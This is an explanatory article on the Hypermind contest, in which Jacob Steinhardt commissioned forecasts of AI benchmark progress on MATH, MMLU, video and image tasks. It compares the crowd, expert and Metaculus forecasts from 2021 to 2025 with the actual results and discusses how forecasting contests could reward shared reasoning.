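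The crowd's own forecasts were also visible, and Steinhardt and Lifland both discussed them in public while the first round was still open. Anyone short of time could have copied them, which would have been a sensible way to earn a share of $20 but would have added no information to the crowd forecast. According to Metaculus, copying its community forecast can earn a decent score, so it often hides the forecast at the start of a tournament question.

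### Why forecasters kept quiet

Hypermind's question pages had very little discussion, which Lifland attributed to the prizes. The prize pool was fixed, so anyone who posted a good argument helped rivals take a larger share. Lifland still linked to an explanation with each forecast, despite having learned on Metaculus that staying silent was an advantage. After Lifland explained a forecast there, the community's forecast tended to move towards it.

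The forecasters did not explain their reasoning, which made the forecasts less useful to Steinhardt, who had asked for them. The crowd's 2021 numbers for MATH implied that AI could reach 80% by about 2028. This seemed "wild" to Steinhardt, who wrote that he was "really curious how the forecasters are reasoning about this". Their reasoning might have persuaded him, or he might have found a mistake in it. With only the forecasts, he had to decide how far to trust a group of mostly anonymous people.

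Requiring comments doesn't seem to work. When the Metaculus tournament on AI progress required three from each forecaster, most wrote very short and uninformative ones, according to Lifland. Lifland's other suggestions include prizes for comments that change people's forecasts, competition between teams, and keeping comments hidden from rivals for a couple of weeks. A delay would have suited this contest especially well, because Hypermind could have shown the comments to Steinhardt immediately and published them when each round closed, without putting their writers at a disadvantage.

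## What did the crowd and Steinhardt expect, and what happened?

In the first round, the crowd expected progress on all four benchmarks and thought MATH scores would rise faster each year. These were its point forecasts, as Steinhardt later reported them:

| Benchmark | Date | Crowd's forecast in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% |
| MATH | June 2023 | 21% |
| MATH | June 2024 | 31% |
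| MATH | June 2025 | 52% |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% |
| Something-Something v2 | June 2022 | 73.0% |
| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | June 2022 | 70.4% |

MATH is the only benchmark for which Steinhardt's later posts repeat the crowd's 2021 forecasts for 2023 to 2025. The predicted scores grow by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7 each year. This looks like exponential growth from a very low start, which would keep scores low for a couple of years before they rose quickly, though the forecasters may not have reasoned this way.

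### Steinhardt and Lifland expected less

Steinhardt didn't write down any numbers of his own in 2021. He said the crowd projected faster progress on mathematics and "broad specialized knowledge" (MMLU) than he would have expected. He called the forecast of more than 50% on MATH by 2025 a big update, and said he now expected more AI progress over the next four years than he had before.

Steinhardt started out more pessimistic than the crowd and moved towards it, but it is unclear how far. When he later wrote that the forecasters had done better than he had, he was comparing them with his view before he saw their forecasts. That comparison fairly describes his intuitions, but nobody can score it.

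Lifland entered forecasts and expected slower progress than the crowd on every benchmark. The gap was largest for MATH in 2025, because Lifland thought the dataset looked extremely challenging.

### The first results

| Benchmark | Record in August 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 48.9% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something v2 | 69.6% | 73.0% | 75.3% |
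| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 66.6% | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were above the crowd's 90% credible intervals. The video and image results were inside the intervals, though somewhat towards the edges. The gain on MATH was more than seven times what the crowd expected, and the gain on MMLU was more than twice what it expected. The video record rose slightly faster than expected. The image record didn't move, so Lifland's lower forecast was probably better for that benchmark.

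On MMLU, the crowd's forecast was already too low within about four months. In December 2021, the AI company DeepMind reported a score of 60.0% for its language model Gopher. The final record came from a later DeepMind model, Chinchilla, which *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced in March. Chinchilla had only a quarter as many parameters as Gopher but trained on about four times as much data. (The paper gives its score as 67.6%, a tenth of a point above the figure Steinhardt used.)

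The MATH record depended much more on timing. Google announced it on June 30, 2022, the day of the deadline, which Steinhardt later heard was a coincidence. The model, Minerva, was Google's language model PaLM with further training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) write in *Minerva* that standard text-cleaning programs often remove mathematical notation, so the researchers made sure to keep it. They also took a majority vote over many solutions to each problem, which helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but usually very few ways to get it right.

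*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports how much each step helped. The largest version of PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH. Training on mathematics raised that to 33.6%, and voting over 64 solutions raised it to 50.3%.

A smaller version of Minerva, with about 62 billion parameters, scored 43.4% with voting. The original trend line had implied that reaching 40% would take $10^{35}$ parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that size alone wouldn't be enough, but the other changes were fairly simple and took only about 15 months.

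If the deadline had been one day earlier, the published record would still have been 6.9%, and the crowd's forecast would have been almost six points too high. People might then have wrongly concluded that forecasters were too optimistic about AI and mathematics. Even without Minerva, a model that anyone could use was already well above the crowd's forecast, but no published result on the full benchmark had shown it. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, OpenAI's latest publicly available language model, and it got 19.1%.

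### Were the forecasters just bad?

The crowd had little money at stake, and Hypermind's cap on standard deviations made some of the crowd's intervals too narrow. Samotsvety's $2,500 forecast of the 2026 MATH record avoided both problems. Steinhardt chose the team for its track record and interest in AI, and its members used Elicit, a tool that didn't restrict the shape of their distribution.

The well-paid specialists had given about a 75% chance that the record would still be below 50.3% in 2026, four years after it reached that level. Their median forecast for 2026 must therefore have been below the crowd's 52% forecast for 2025. This means they expected slower progress than the crowd, whose members were competing for a few dollars each.

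This is good evidence that low pay and a bad entry form don't explain the miss on MATH. But it is only one forecast, and it isn't independent of Lifland's pessimism, since Lifland was on the team.

Steinhardt also argued that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the crowd. He had been more pessimistic about progress than the crowd, and he thought most researchers were more pessimistic than he was. He said he expected "somewhat" faster progress than the median researcher, though some of his students thought the difference was much larger. He also cited someone who had told his group that MATH was too hard to be a useful dataset.

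There is no direct test of this. Cotra and Piper (2023), writing on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, reported finding no advance predictions like Steinhardt's from other researchers. They did point to a mid-2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which machine-learning experts expected several milestones to take years, including writing an essay for a high-school history class. ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached these milestones within months. This makes Steinhardt's claim more plausible, but the survey covered different tasks and didn't compare the experts with a crowd of generalists.

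A commenter on Steinhardt's review suggested looking at what usually happens after researchers publish a new benchmark. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the record rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH. The commenter also noted that researchers had tried very few models and methods on MATH by 2021, so the low record was weak evidence of how hard the problems would be for a serious attempt. On this view, forecasters should have given even a score of 80% in 2022 more than a 5% chance.

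The commenter admitted to making this argument after the fact. One similar benchmark is also not enough to show that such jumps are common, and a forecaster could have found others where scores barely moved. But even without predicting Minerva, a forecaster who gave a LAMBADA-sized jump a one-in-ten chance would have had a much wider interval than the crowd, even with the same median.

### The second year

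In July 2022, Steinhardt published his first numerical forecasts, for June 2023. They came from a one-hour exercise in which his research group listed considerations, looked up information, made forecasts, discussed them and revised them.

In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt estimated the MATH record in several ways. It had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and at that rate it would have reached about 85%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first big gain, so he guessed that MATH would improve at 60% of its earlier pace, which gave 71%. He also added up the likely gains from specific improvements, such as a better way of choosing among Minerva's solutions, and again got 71%. After looking at Metaculus' slightly higher forecast, he settled on a median of 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%.

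For MMLU, he started from the fact that Chinchilla and Minerva were good at different things. Minerva got 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, and Chinchilla got 54.9%. These make up 19 of the 57 subjects, so a model with the strengths of both would gain

$(75.0-54.9)\times\frac{19}{57}\approx 6.7$

points over Chinchilla's 67.5%, reaching 74.2%. Steinhardt thought other improvements would add to this, and his median was 82%.

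| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd, mid-July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | similar to Steinhardt's |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The Hypermind crowd had more than tripled its original forecast of 21% for MATH. On MMLU, however, its median was lower than the score Steinhardt expected from simply combining two existing models, and he said publicly at the time that the median seemed too low. The crowd had another month to respond before the round closed, but the result was still far outside its final distribution. Google's Flan-PaLM had passed the July median by October 2022, with 75.2%, and GPT-4 then set the record.

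Steinhardt did much better than he had in 2021. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. He also checked his reasoning. It was mostly right for MMLU, where the gain came from larger and better-trained general models, as he expected. For MATH, he had expected researchers to train on more mathematical text than Minerva's 26 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), but the new record-holder used only 1.5 billion at that stage. Steinhardt guessed that much of its improvement came from training on correct solutions that the model itself had written, which he hadn't specifically predicted.

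He then ranked the groups. Metaculus and Steinhardt were about equal at the top, followed by the AI experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, and finally the Hypermind crowd.

Only the comparison between Metaculus, Steinhardt and Hypermind used the actual results, and it depended on two questions, MATH and MMLU. Steinhardt thought Hypermind's MATH forecast was better than his own because it was narrower and still included the result. Hypermind came last because of its MMLU forecast.

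The tournament hadn't asked about 2023. To rank its participants, Steinhardt compared their forecasts for 2024 with Metaculus's forecasts from August 2023. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU record would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. Results should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile only 5% of the time, so both groups looked too cautious, but this conclusion depends on Metaculus being about right.

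*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, overstates these results when it concludes that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year. Except for Steinhardt's own views, the comparison is between informal remarks and formal forecasts by different people. Steinhardt also suggested that experts who choose to register a forecast are more likely to be right.

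### 2024 and 2025

If Hypermind or Steinhardt published official results for the last two years, they are hard to find. Metaculus closed its matching MATH question on June 29, 2025, and still listed it as awaiting resolution in October. Its MMLU question, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), had the same status in November.

Barnett's Metaculus question about the best MATH score by January 1, 2025 resolved at 94.8%. Since a record can't fall, the June 2025 record was at least that high if the score met the contest's rules. It probably did, because Barnett's question had stricter rules on calculators, but Steinhardt might have objected to the model's training data, as he did with one result in 2023.

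The crowd originally forecast 52% for June 2025, which was at least 43 points too low. It had forecast 31% for June 2024, but the record by then must have been at least 69.6%, the previous year's figure, which is more than twice the forecast.

Even forecasters who had seen the 2022 jump expected too little progress. In July 2022, Metaculus' median forecast for MATH accuracy in June 2025 was 88%, and AI systems passed that at least six months early. The 94.8% they reached means about 5 wrong answers per 100 problems, rather than the 12 implied by the forecast.

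GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU is the minimum result for both 2024 and 2025. Metaculus had expected 88% and 93% for those years. The video and image benchmarks don't seem to have an official ruling after 2022, so anyone scoring those forecasts would have to apply the contest's rules to the papers and leaderboards themselves.

### Other forecasts of AI progress

The larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, summarised the scores for the first 38 questions to resolve in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). The superforecasters had given a 9.3% probability to the actual outcome on MATH and 7.2% to the one on MMLU. The experts had given 21.4% and 25%.

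Steinhardt's guess about this tournament was right. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated progress on the benchmarks, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had also given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

But across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress on some climate technologies, such as cheap hydrogen from renewable electricity. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple program that extended existing trends, although MATH had few past results to extend in 2021.

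Forecasts made for 2025 were mostly much closer. Epoch AI reported these medians from the AI Digest survey:

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
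| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for FrontierMath is striking because the record was even lower than MATH's had been in 2021. But shortly after the survey opened, OpenAI's o3 model raised the record to 24%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, about two-thirds of the participants made their forecasts after o3, so most of them already knew about the first big jump. The same was true of the people who forecast MATH in July 2022, but not of those who did so in 2021.

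Half of these forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group had less reason than most to assume slow progress. They still underestimated scores on Cybench, a hacking test, partly because some thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on it.

Whether the other medians were close depends on the measure. OSWorld's result was 12.6 points above the forecast, a bigger miss than the Hypermind crowd's 10.4 points on MMLU in 2022. (Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when it had the result as 66.3%, a figure it later corrected.) But the OSWorld forecasters predicted about three-quarters of the actual improvement, compared with less than half for the Hypermind crowd on MMLU.
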